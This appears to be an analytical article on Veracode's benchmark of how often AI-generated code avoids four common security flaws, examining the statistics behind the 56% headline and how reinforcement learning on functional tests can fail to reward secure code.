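# Veracode's 56% secure-code finding: what it means for training signals and developer practice

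## What Veracode's 56% figure measures

Veracode is an American company that sells tools for finding security flaws in software. Since July 2025 it has published results from a recurring test of large language models, the AI systems that write text and code on request. The main result is the share of programming tasks in which a model's code is free of one particular known flaw. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), a press release of 28 July 2026, gave that share as 56%. In late October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62% for a newer set of models.

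A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as hand over other customers' records. Security specialists classify vulnerabilities using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of flaw. Veracode's test covers four CWE entries.

AI companies can read the 56% as a sign of what their training rewards and what it leaves out. Software teams have a more immediate use for it, since they must decide how much checking AI-written code needs before it reaches customers. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) estimates that such code makes up roughly half of everything programmers commit (save to a project's shared record) in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools.

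A model learns to program in two main ways. Its makers first train it on a very large amount of existing code, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next, so it reproduces whatever habits are common in that code. They then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or a person gives each one a score, called the reward, and higher-scoring answers become more likely. Example code and rewards are both training signals, meaning information used in training to determine which outputs the model produces more often. For code, an easy reward to compute is functional correctness, or whether the code does what the programmer asked for on a set of test inputs. Veracode's researchers test finished models, without training them, and record what they write when nobody mentions security.

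### A function with a gap

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes the test design, which later rounds have kept. The 80 tasks cover four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each pairing of language and flaw. Each task is a single function in which the researchers replaced part of the code with a comment describing what the missing lines should do. The model receives this function and an instruction to fill the gap, but not the rest of the application. The instruction doesn't mention security.

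The report's sample task is in Python. A function takes a user's ID, opens a database, and has a gap where the query should be; the comment asks for all columns of the users table where the ID matches. A model could fill the gap with either of these lines:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

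Both lines return the same record when given an ordinary ID. The upper line is flawed because it puts the user's text directly into the database command. The lower line sends the text separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command.

Veracode compiles the finished function where the language requires it, then checks it with its own scanner. The scanner uses static analysis (often called SAST, for static application security testing), which examines code's text and structure for flaws without running it. The model passes a task if the scanner does not find the flaw that the task targets, and the security pass rate is the share of tasks the model passes. Code that fails to compile counts against a separate syntax score and never reaches the scanner.

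Veracode kept the prompt bare to test what the model does by default, since a model will probably copy the style of any database queries already in the surrounding code. The researchers also argued that programmers mostly think about what the code should do and do not always notice that a request has security implications. They varied the names and structure of the functions so that a variable's name would not too often reveal that its contents needed cleaning.

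Veracode chose flaws that met three conditions. Each flaw had to be important, judged by the Top Ten list of web security risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation. There had to be at least one safe and one unsafe way to satisfy the same request. And Veracode's scanner had to detect the flaw accurately enough that nobody needed to review the results by hand. The second condition ruled out some well-known flaws, such as path manipulation, in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is supposed to expose. A model cannot fully prevent this without knowing which file paths are legitimate in that application.

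### The four flaws

Two of the four flaws depend heavily on tainted data, which is data that an outside user can control and that a program must make safe before certain uses. A name typed into a form is tainted, and it is still tainted when the program stores it and reads it back a month later.

The flaw in the Python example is SQL injection (CWE-89). SQL is the language programs use to work with databases. If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of an ID, the query selects every row where the ID is empty or 1 equals 1. Because 1 always equals 1, the database returns the whole table.

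Weak cryptography (CWE-327) means using an algorithm that specialists have broken or consider risky. In Python, `hashlib.md5(data)` uses MD5, an old algorithm, to compute a short fingerprint of a file. An attacker can construct two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint. `hashlib.sha256(data)` also computes a fingerprint, but its algorithm has no such known weakness.

Cross-site scripting (XSS, CWE-80) happens when a website puts a user's text into a page and other visitors' browsers run it as code. In JavaScript, `box.innerHTML = comment` has this flaw if the comment came from a stranger, while `box.textContent = comment` displays the same characters as plain text. A successful attacker can take over the session of anyone who opens the page.

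In log injection (CWE-117), an attacker forges entries in the record a program keeps of its activity. A harmless-looking line such as `log.info("Login failed for " + name)` makes this possible. If the name contains a line break followed by "Login succeeded for admin", the log gains a false entry that an investigator may later believe. Removing line breaks and similar characters from the name before writing it prevents this.

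For the first two flaws, the safe code is always the right choice. A query that sends its values separately works whether or not an attacker supplied them, and there is ordinarily no reason to choose a broken algorithm. XSS and log injection are harder because, as Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) explains, a programmer has to know where the data came from. Text may pass through several functions, be stored in a variable, be converted and appear in a web page many files away from the form where a user typed it.

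### The results of July 2026

The 56% average is one point higher than the 55% in the first report, which Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) announced on 30 July 2025. Over the same period, models became almost perfect at writing code that compiles, with a syntax pass rate of 99.9% in Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the summer leaderboard of eleven models at 68%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 followed at 62% (Underhill, 2026, *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*). Six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%, with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max last at 50%.

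In its press release Veracode also divided the results by kind of model, by size and by language. The rates for the four flaws, in the last rows of the table, come from Veracode's own article on the full report:

| Group | Security pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Models specialised for coding | 51% |
| General-purpose models | 52% |
| Reasoning models | 56% |
| Other models | 51% |
| Large models (over 100 billion parameters) | 53% |
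| Medium and small models | 51% each |
| Python, the best language | 63% |
| Java, the worst | 30% |
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Veracode suggests that these steps work like an internal code review. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

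Veracode published the report a week before Black Hat, a security conference held in Las Vegas from 4 to 7 August, and invited visitors to its stand there to discuss it. The trade site eSecurity Planet covered the figure in an article by Underhill on 12 August. Three days later, the Russian technology site iXBT published Darth Sahara (2026), *ИИ-код почти всегда работает, но безопасным оказывается лишь в 56% случаев* ("AI code almost always works, but is secure in only 56% of cases").

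### Why so many models score about 50%

Pass rates vary much more between the four flaws than between kinds of model, and this variation explains most of the average. XSS and log injection make up 40 of the 80 tasks. A model that always wrote safe database queries and chose sound cryptographic algorithms, but never sanitized data before displaying or logging it, would pass the other 40 tasks and score 50%. More than half the models on the leaderboard score within three points of that.

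At the published rates, a typical model passes about 34 of the 40 tasks on SQL injection and cryptography and between 5 and 6 of the 40 on the other two flaws. A model has to pass some of the harder 40 to score well above 50%. GPT-5.5's 68% is about 54 of the 80 tasks, so it must have passed at least 14 of the harder 40, even if it passed all of the easier ones.

The meaning of a failure in that half is debatable. To clean the right data, a model must work out which variables are tainted, but each task contains only one function, and Veracode acknowledged in 2025 that "the models have no way of determining this information." When models did clean something, they were often responding to a suggestive name such as "username". Veracode excluded path manipulation because a model would lack knowledge specific to the application, yet a similar lack affects half of the tasks it kept.

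At least for XSS, programmers can avoid the flaw without knowing where each piece of text came from, if they apply the same fix everywhere. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, observes that the fix is nearly always to use `textContent` instead of `innerHTML`, or a page template that neutralises text by default. Vonk thinks log injection is different, because there is no safe function to call and the programmer has to follow the data through the whole application. That seems too strong, since code can strip line breaks from whatever it logs without knowing the source. But cleaning everything garbles text that the program has already neutralised, and it doesn't work for pages that need to insert formatted HTML.

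So the low scores on XSS and log injection show that, by default, models usually use a variable of unknown origin without sanitizing it. This weakness matters in practice because developers who ask for a single function often supply no more context than Veracode did. The scores are much weaker evidence of whether a model could trace tainted data through a project it could read.

### The headline and its breakdowns

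Veracode's overall figure of 56% is nearly seven points higher than the mean of its published rates for the four flaws. Each flaw has 20 tasks, so the overall rate should equal that mean, which is (83 + 87 + 15 + 12) / 4, or about 49%.

The other breakdowns don't average to 56% either. Python scored highest of the four languages at 63% and Java lowest at 30%, so even if C# and JavaScript had both matched Python, the average would be just under 55%. Coding models scored 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so no weighting of the two gives 56%. The same is true of the three size groups, the highest of which scored 53%.

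The numbers probably cover different sets of models. The download page for Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives 56% as the average across more than 100 models, and separately mentions that Veracode tested 11 new ones that summer. On the leaderboard, three of the eleven scored 68%, 62% and 62%, six scored between 50% and 53%, and the remaining two must have scored between 53% and 62%. The mean of the eleven is therefore between 54.5% and 57.4%, which is consistent with 56%. Vonk found the same thing more precisely in the October 2026 round, where the 18 leaderboard scores average 62.1%, in line with the headline figure, while the flaw rates average only 50.4%.

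On this evidence, 56% is most likely the mean of the eleven newest models, whatever the wording around it, and the breakdowns pool all or most of the models that Veracode has tested since it began. This remains an inference. Veracode has not explained the weighting, and the first report already had a similar mismatch without any separate leaderboard to account for it:

| Round | Headline | Mean of the four flaw rates | Mean of the four language rates |
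| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 55% | 47.9% | 50.7% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 49.0% | 51.5% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 49.3% | at most 54.8% |

The last two columns should also agree with each other, since both divide the same 80 tasks. Part of the difference may come from a filter Veracode applied to its charts, which drops a model from a group unless more than half of its code in that group compiles. An older model that could not write working C# would then be left out of the C# average but still count in the Python one.

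The mismatch matters for anyone who uses the breakdowns to judge current models. By the spring of 2026, Veracode had tested more than 150 models. If eleven newcomers that scored ten points higher than their predecessors joined a pool of that size, the pooled average would rise by only about 0.7 points. The 15% and 12% rates for the hard flaws, XSS and log injection, may therefore describe older models better than current ones. If the eleven newest models did no better than the pool on SQL injection and cryptography, they would have had to pass about 27% of the XSS and log injection tasks, twice the published rate, to average 56% overall. The often-repeated increase from 55% to 56% may likewise compare eleven recent models with a hundred older ones.

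### How finely the test can rank models

Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the rise from 55% to 56% is less than one task. The six models between 50% and 53% passed about 40 to 42 tasks each, a difference too small to justify choosing one over another.

Chance adds more uncertainty than rounding does. If the 80 tasks are independent draws from a larger pool of similar tasks, the 95% margin of error on a score of 56% is 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 80), or about 11 points either way. A model that scored 56% on these tasks could plausibly score anywhere from 45% to 67% on another set of the same kind. Assuming independence understates the margin, because the five versions of a task share a language and a flaw, so a model will tend to pass or fail them together. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than their separate margins suggest, since both models face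 the same tasks.

By this measure, GPT-5.5's lead over the bottom of the table is probably real, because the gap is 18 points and the margin of error on a difference between two such scores is about 15. Chance could explain both its lead over the models at 62% and its shortfall of three or four tasks against the previous year's best score of 72%, which Veracode summed up as "Even the best got worse".

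Averages over many models are steadier than single scores, but they all rest on the same 80 tasks. SamHouston (2026) reasonably calls the one-point gap between coding and general-purpose models "essentially noise" in *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, a post on Veracode's user forum. The five-point advantage of reasoning models corresponds to four tasks, and it is harder to dismiss because Veracode had already found reasoning models ahead in the autumn of 2025. However, reasoning models also differ from the others in age, maker and training, so the comparison cannot show that writing out reasoning steps makes the code safer.

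### Limits of the benchmark

Veracode tested raw models, which answered a single request without tools or a chance to review their work. Many developers now use coding agents, which are models with tools to read a project, edit files and run commands. An agent can look up where a variable came from, information the benchmark withholds, and can run a scanner on its own work. In many companies, a person also reviews the code. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) correctly distinguishes how often models generate flaws, which the 56% figure relates to, from how often those flaws reach production, which Veracode did not measure.

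The benchmark also does not test whether the code works. A syntax pass rate near 100% shows only that nearly all of the code compiles, though some coverage took it to mean that the code works. A model could pass a security check by writing a function that does nothing, such as one that never runs the query. Veracode manually reviewed a small subset of the output in 2025 and found such cases extremely rare, so they probably do not distort the 56% figure by much. Still, the benchmark cannot show how often code is both working and secure.

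Another study from the same month measured that directly. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave four models 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. Checkmarx, a competitor of Veracode, funded the work. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, but only 24% to 36% of their answers were both correct and free of the flaw that the task targeted. These rates can't be compared with Veracode's because the tasks were different. They are still better evidence than a syntax score for the broader claim that models have become good at writing working code without becoming equally good at writing secure code.

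The scanner's verdict is a proxy for whether the code is secure. Static analysis always produces some false alarms and some misses. Veracode's scanner follows data from one function to another, but the company describes it as neither flow sensitive nor path sensitive, which means it does not fully account for the order in which statements run or which branch the program takes. Code that rejects dangerous input in an earlier branch might fail for that reason. Veracode says its scanner is highly accurate on these four flaws but gives no error rate in its account of the method. A pass can also overstate how secure the code is, because it means only that the scanner did not find the one flaw the task was about, and the same function may have others.

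Nobody gave the 80 tasks to human programmers under the same conditions, so a manager can't use the 56% figure to judge whether AI-written code is more or less secure than the code it replaces. A person who saw only one function and a comment would also have to guess which data was tainted, and Veracode concedes that people find tracing tainted data difficult too.

Finally, Veracode sells scanners and repair tools for the flaws it counts, and it recommends several of them by name in its press release. This does not make the data wrong. Veracode has published its method in some detail, and it uses the same 80 tasks every time, which makes its rounds easier to compare than those of most similar tests. The commercial interest is more visible in how the company describes the result. Its researchers built every task around a place where a flaw could occur, whereas a large part of any real program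 has no place for SQL injection or a forged log entry. Darth Sahara noted that Veracode warns against treating the failure rate as the share of vulnerable code in real projects. Yet Veracode also told business readers that the 44% failure rate now "applies to half a codebase", a claim the benchmark cannot support.

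## Why functional tests do not reward secure code

A functional test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer. It can distinguish two versions of a program only if their outputs differ on at least one of those inputs. Many security flaws change how a program handles an attacker's input but not how it handles ordinary input. So when an AI company uses functional tests to compute the reward in reinforcement learning, secure and insecure versions of the same function can earn the same reward.

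### Two answers with the same test results

Veracode's Python task, the function that looks up a user by ID, is small enough to check by hand. The unsafe way to fill the gap, joining the user's text to the query, is called concatenation. The safe way, passing the text separately, is called a parameterised query. Suppose a test database holds three users, and user 2 is called Ben. A programmer who wants to know whether the function works might write these tests:

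```python
assert get_user_data("2") == [(2, "Ben")]   # an existing user
assert get_user_data("99") == []            # no such user
```

Both versions of the function pass both tests, and further tests of the same kind, with user 1 or an empty ID, would not separate them. This one does:

```python
assert get_user_data("' OR '1'='1") == []
```

Nobody in the database has that ID, so the parameterised query correctly returns an empty list, while the concatenated query returns all three users. But a programmer would write this test only with SQL injection already in mind, which makes it a security test. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* that running the code is enough to check that it works, but checking security also requires hostile inputs and some way to recognise a violation.

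The other three flaws in Veracode's test are just as hard to notice on ordinary input. A file's fingerprint changes when the file does, whether the code uses MD5 or SHA-256. A comment such as "Nice photo" looks the same on a web page whether the code inserts it as HTML or as plain text. The log entry for a user called Ann is the same whether or not the code strips line breaks.

Functional tests sometimes catch a security flaw by accident. If the function searched by surname, an ordinary test with the name O'Brien would break the concatenated query, because the database would treat the apostrophe as the end of the text. User IDs rarely contain apostrophes, so functional tests of the lookup task are unlikely to expose the flaw this way.

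Veracode ran no functional tests on the answers it collected, partly because it is hard to write a test that checks whether a database query does the right thing. Le and colleagues used SusVibes, a benchmark with both functional and security tests for 186 Python tasks set in full software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working through a coding agent called OpenCode, passed the functional tests on 93% of the tasks (173) and the security tests on 28% (53). At least 120 of its solutions therefore passed the functional tests but failed the security tests. A reward based only on the functional tests would have counted all 173 as successes.

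### What reinforcement learning does with equal scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task and a program gives each attempt a reward. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group:

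A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the user lookup, five with concatenation and three with a parameterised query. An attempt's reward is 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and all eight pass. The mean reward is 1, so the top of the fraction is 1 − 1 = 0 for every attempt. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to it so that the division gives 0 instead of an error. Every advantage is therefore 0, so the rewards for this task do not change the model, and it will go on concatenating in about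 five attempts out of eight.

Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, which, if anything, preserves the habit. Training on thousands of other tasks may still change how the model writes queries as a side effect, but the reward for the lookup task would not correct this.

Secure code can also do worse than insecure code on functional tests. In Python, a parameterised query takes its value in a one-item tuple, `(user_id,)`. The comma is easy to forget, and without it Python treats each character of the ID as a separate value. A query for user 2 still works, but a query for user 42 causes an error because it has room for one value and receives two.

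If one of the three parameterised attempts contains this mistake and a test uses ID 42, seven attempts earn 1 and one earns 0. The mean is then 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.33. The table compares this case with the one where everything passes, and with a search by surname where a test includes O'Brien:

| Test results | Advantage of each concatenated attempt | Advantages of the three parameterised attempts | Training favours |
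| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All eight pass | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Neither |
| One parameterised attempt fails | +0.38 | +0.38, +0.38, −2.65 | Concatenation |
| All five concatenated attempts fail | −0.77 | +1.29, +1.29, +1.29 | Parameterised queries |

In the middle row, the concatenated attempts receive +1.89 in total and the parameterised ones −1.89. The missing comma is unrelated to security, but GRPO lowers the probability of the whole failed attempt, including its use of a parameterised query. This stops once the model reliably writes the comma, but by then it may rarely write parameterised queries.

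Let s be the share of attempts that are secure, p the probability that a secure attempt passes the functional tests, and q the same probability for an insecure one. Over many attempts, secure ones score an average of (1 − s)(p − q) above the group mean. The sign of this difference depends only on whether secure or insecure attempts pass the tests more often, not on how dangerous the flaw is.

For cross-site scripting, p can stay below q even with more practice. Code that escapes text before putting it into a page turns "Tom & Jerry" into `Tom &amp; Jerry`, which a browser displays correctly. A carelessly written test that compares the page's source with the original string would fail the safe version every time.

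### Training on unit tests alone

The arithmetic shows what could happen, but to measure the actual effect, researchers have to score the same model for security before and after training it on functional rewards alone. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, as part of a larger study of rewards that include security.

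They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model from Alibaba, in versions with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For the functional reward they took the share of unit tests that an answer passed, with a penalty if the code did not run. They judged security with a static analyser of their own, which looks for paths from user input to places where it could do harm. One set of tasks, SafeSQL, targets SQL injection and has 85 tasks for scoring. The other, SecCodePLT+, covers 17 types of flaw and has 164. The table gives the share of answers that passed each check before and after training on the functional reward alone:

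| Tasks | Model size | Unit tests | Security check | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeSQL | 0.5 billion | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 20% → 2% |
| SafeSQL | 3 billion | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 27% → 6% |
| SafeSQL | 7 billion | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 59% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5 billion | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 4% → 9% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3 billion | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 11% → 21% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7 billion | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 11% → 29% |

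On SafeSQL, the largest model's secure answers fell from 75 out of 85 to 5. Answers that passed both the security and functional checks also fell, from 50 to 3, so the drop can't be explained by broken code that the analyser passed only because it contained no working query. Such code might still have inflated the model's original score.

This is much worse than we would expect from a reward that merely ignores security. All three models ended up between 5% and 8% from quite different starting points, so the training probably favoured insecure queries. An obvious possible explanation is that secure code failed the unit tests more often, as in the example with the missing comma, but the totals for the largest model don't show this. Before training, 50 of its 75 secure answers passed the unit tests (67%), compared with 5 of its 10 insecure ones. Ten answers are too few for a firm comparison,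 and they may have come from harder tasks. The effect of training depends on how secure and insecure attempts at the same task compare, which we can't work out from totals. Yao and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of balance between the two goals, but they don't explain what caused it.

The results on SecCodePLT+ are milder. The largest model's secure answers fell from 64 to 57 out of 164, a drop that could be due to chance. The number of answers that both worked and were secure rose from 18 to 47, because far more of its answers now worked. A company that looked only at that combined number would conclude that functional training had helped.

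Yao and colleagues also trained the models on general programming problems and checked the answers for maintainability, using a tool that flags problems such as missing type annotations. These annotations state what kind of data a variable holds. Python ignores them when it runs a program, so unit tests cannot detect that they are missing. With the functional reward alone, the pass rate on the maintainability check went from 14.1% to 14.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 15.8% to 15.0% for the 7-billion one, and from 21.8% to 17.3% for the smallest. The results for the two larger models are close to what the zero-advantage example would suggest. But their functional scores also rose by only six to eight points on these problems, so the training may have changed them less.

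It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial models. The three Qwen models are small and were trained on only 339 SafeSQL tasks and 655 from SecCodePLT+, whereas a commercial model learns from a much wider range of work. Yao and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, which is older than GRPO and compares each attempt with a predicted reward instead of a group average. They also built their analyser to catch as many flaws as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms. But the same analyser had passed 75 of the 85 SafeSQL answers before training, so the code must have changed in some way that the analyser detects.

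*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) contains a related but weaker comparison. In its main experiment, the coding model earns a reward when a second AI model judges that its answer contains no security flaw. When trained without that reward, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 48.1% for security across two benchmarks, compared with 47.6% before training. But the remaining rewards didn't test whether the code worked. They mainly favoured answers in the right format and of about the same length as the original model's. The comparison therefore suggests only that reinforcement learning does not inherently damage security. Le and colleagues have no similar comparison, because every model they trained received some reward for security.

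### Veracode's explanations

Veracode has expanded its explanation of why models' security scores are low and have hardly moved. In July 2025 it blamed insecure example code and missing context. Public code nearly always compiles, because programmers rarely save code that doesn't, so models trained on it become very good at syntax. The same code contains many unrepaired flaws, and some of it, such as the teaching application WebGoat, is insecure on purpose. Veracode thought it unlikely that AI companies label examples as secure or insecure, and concluded that models learn to treat both as acceptable. For cross-site scripting and log injection, it added that a single function does not show which data is tainted.

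In the spring of 2026 Veracode repeated these causes and added others. It argued that training aims at functional correctness "as judged by unit tests, code compilation, and user acceptance", and that security is seldom part of the feedback because secure and insecure code often produce the same output. It also cited competition among AI companies on "time to working code" and a culture among developers of getting things to work first and securing them later. Veracode's undated essay *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control* likewise says that security is "almost never what an LLM is implicitly rewarded to provide."

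User acceptance belongs in that list because AI companies can train on people's reactions as well as test results. According to the essay, developers under deadline pressure accept working code they do not fully understand. Their approval may then indicate as little about the code's security as passing a unit test does.

The differences between flaws and between languages allow a rough check of these explanations. Missing context fits log injection best. The pass rate was 12% in July 2025, 13% in spring 2026, 12% that summer and, according to Vonk, 12.6% in October 2026. A model can't find information that the task leaves out, so it can pass only by habitually cleaning whatever it logs. Functional tests don't reward that habit either, so missing context and a lack of reward for secure code would each produce a low score. Veracode's test can't separate the two explanations, but a test that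 gave the model the whole project might.

In the spring, Veracode also attributed the low scores partly to the design of language models, which it considers unsuited to following data through many lines and files. Its tasks can't support that claim because each contains a single function, with no other code to follow data through.

The Java results give some support to the idea that models copy old code. Veracode argues that programmers had already written a lot of Java before SQL injection became widely known. It reported a 30% pass rate for Java in the summer of 2026, or about six of the 20 Java tasks. Even if all six were SQL injection or cryptography tasks, models would have passed only 60% of the ten such tasks in Java, compared with about 85% across all four languages. Missing context cannot explain the lower rate in Java, because a model needs no context to avoid those two flaws.

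Old code is a plausible alternative explanation, though Veracode has not compared the Java code that models train on with their training code in other languages. Java's score is rising slowly, from 28.5% in July 2025 to 31% in October 2026 by Vonk's account. Veracode described Java in July as the only language with a clear and consistent upward trend. Newer training code could cause that rise, and so could deliberate tuning for the languages that large companies use, which Veracode suggested in October 2025.

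The same explanation fits the SQL injection results poorly. Models passed 82% of the SQL injection tasks in Veracode's spring update and 83% in the summer. In the spring update, Veracode wrote that models learn from frequency rather than correctness, and that they see thousands of concatenated queries in training and far fewer parameterised ones. If both statements were true, models would concatenate most of the time. Perhaps parameterised queries are more common in the training code than Veracode assumes. The training data also includes security guides and code reviews that warn against concatenation, as Veracode mentions elsewhere in the update, and some later stage of training may reinforce the safe version.

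A reward that is the same for secure and insecure code explains the flat trend well, because it would leave each security pass rate roughly where earlier training put it. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Veracode's pass rates went from 80% to 83% for SQL injection, from 86% to 87% for cryptography and from 14% to 15% for cross-site scripting, and stayed at 12% for log injection. But functional skill has risen steeply. Lagonsin reports that in Kabanov's tests, the newest models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation.

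But a reward that does not depend on security cannot explain why scores stay at a particular level. That level could be 83% or 12%, so the gap between the scores for different flaws must come from something else, such as the example code or the information in the task. The flat trend also does not prove that the reward is independent of security. If the example code has not changed much, as Veracode maintains, models that learned only from examples would also have flat scores.

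Veracode's results are evidence against a stronger version of the argument, in which functional rewards push commercial models towards insecure code as strongly as they pushed the small Qwen models on SafeSQL. An effect that strong would be visible in the scores, but every model on the summer leaderboard scored at least 50%, or 40 of 80 tasks. A model that failed nearly all the SQL injection tasks would have to pass almost half of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks to reach that score. So either functional rewards do less damage when the training tasks are more varied, or other parts of commercial training offset the damage.

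Market pressure and developer culture are harder to assess because Veracode offers no measurement that would test either explanation. They might explain why AI companies reward working code and neglect security, but they should affect all four flaws equally, and the scores for those flaws range from 12% to 87%. They also apply to the whole industry, so they don't explain why OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models scored higher.

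### What outsiders know about commercial training

Veracode has not run any training experiments and cannot see how AI companies train their models. In 2025 it called its account a hypothesis and said it did not know whether companies label code as secure. The spring 2026 update presents the claim about training objectives as fact, without citing any company's description of its methods. The claim may well be right, since unit tests are easy to run and give a clear result, but the benchmark is not evidence for it.

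When Veracode tried to explain GPT-5's results in October 2025, it looked at OpenAI's model card, a public description of the model and its safety tests. The card includes scores on capture-the-flag contests, in which a model tries to break into software set up for the purpose. Veracode took this as a sign that OpenAI cares about such skills, and thought the company had probably trained the model to perform well on them. The scores are at most indirect evidence that OpenAI rewarded secure code in training, because a company can test a skill without rewarding it, and breaking into a program is a different task from writing one that others can't break into.

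An AI company could test the effect directly using the copies of a model it saves during training. It could give the same coding tasks to the copies from just before and just after the stage that rewards passing tests, then score the answers for both function and security.

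## Two rises in Veracode's scores

Veracode's scores have clearly risen twice. In October 2025 a few OpenAI models scored well above the usual range, and a year later the average for a whole round rose by six points. If nothing in commercial training improved the security of code, the scores would have stayed flat apart from chance, so anyone who argues that training neglects security has to account for both rises.

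### GPT-5 in October 2025

In its October 2025 update, Veracode listed scores for 20 models released between April and September of that year. GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of the tasks and GPT-5 passed 70%, while OpenAI's previous generations had scored between 50% and 60%. The table shows some of the results and whether each one comes from a reasoning model:

| Model | Maker | Reasons first | Security pass rate |
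| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | Yes | 72% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes | 70% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | Yes | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Yes | 65% |
| o4 Mini | OpenAI | Yes | 59% |
| o4 Mini High | OpenAI | Yes, for longer | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | No | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Yes | 59% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Yes | 55% |
| gpt-5-chat | OpenAI | No | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Optional | 50% |

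The ten OpenAI models on the full list averaged 61%, and the ten from other companies averaged 52%. Veracode found a slight upward trend over time and attributed all of it to OpenAI's newest reasoning models.

The most interesting comparison is between GPT-5 and gpt-5-chat, two models from the same family whose scores are 18 points apart, or about 14 tasks. The margin of error on such a difference is about 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Reasoning is the obvious difference between the two, but OpenAI offers them as separate models, and their training may have differed in other ways.

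The scores of OpenAI's older models suggest that reasoning alone is not enough to raise the score. o4 Mini High, which is o4 Mini set to reason for longer, scored the same as o4 Mini, and GPT-4.1 matched them both without reasoning. Grok 4 also reasons, but it scored only three points above gpt-5-chat. So either the GPT-5 models reason about code differently, or they learned something the earlier models did not.

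### What a score of 72% requires

GPT-5 Mini's score of 72% on 80 tasks is about 58 passes. Even if it passed all 40 of the easier tasks, on SQL injection and weak cryptography, it must have passed about 18 of the 40 harder ones, on cross-site scripting and log injection, or 44%. If it passed the easier tasks at the July 2025 average of 83%, it must have passed 61% of the harder ones. The July 2025 average for the harder tasks was about 13%.

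Veracode nevertheless reported no improvement on those two flaws that October. Its averages probably include many older models, whose low scores would hide progress by a few new ones. A model that passed 13% of the harder tasks and all of the easier ones would score 56.5% overall. Nine of the 20 models scored higher, so they must have passed more than 13% of the harder tasks.

Veracode has not published individual models' results for each type of flaw, so GPT-5 Mini's extra passes may have come from cross-site scripting tasks, log injection tasks or both. Either way, it must have sanitized data of unknown origin far more often than most models did, so missing context makes the harder tasks difficult but not impossible.

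### Veracode's two hypotheses

Veracode offered two possible reasons for OpenAI's lead. First, OpenAI may have tuned its models for security work, which Veracode inferred from the hacking contests in GPT-5's model card. Veracode contrasted this with a trend at other AI companies towards suppressing potentially harmful behaviour, which often makes models refuse questions about attack techniques. Second, OpenAI may have trained its models' reasoning on examples that included high-quality code or showed models reasoning well about security.

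The low score of gpt-5-chat fits the reasoning hypothesis somewhat better. If OpenAI had tuned the whole family for security, gpt-5-chat should have benefited too. But OpenAI could have tuned only the reasoning models, in which case both hypotheses predict the same scores.

Veracode tested neither hypothesis. A first test could run a single model on the 80 tasks at several reasoning settings and examine the text it generates before each answer. If references to attackers or untrusted input appear mainly in the tasks it passes, reasoning about security is probably part of the cause. Outside researchers could do this without OpenAI's help because anyone can download and run gpt-oss-120b, and they could use similar tasks if Veracode kept its own private.

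In a press release that November, Veracode (2025) presented the idea about reasoning as a finding, describing OpenAI's progress as "directly tied to" reasoning alignment. In the October update, Veracode had used that term for the way OpenAI trained its models to reason, but in the press release it used the term to mean that models evaluate and filter their own output in several steps before producing code. Veracode also recommended reasoning models to development teams for their "clear security advantages". The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini support that advice, but Grok 4's score doesn't.

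### No further gain in spring 2026

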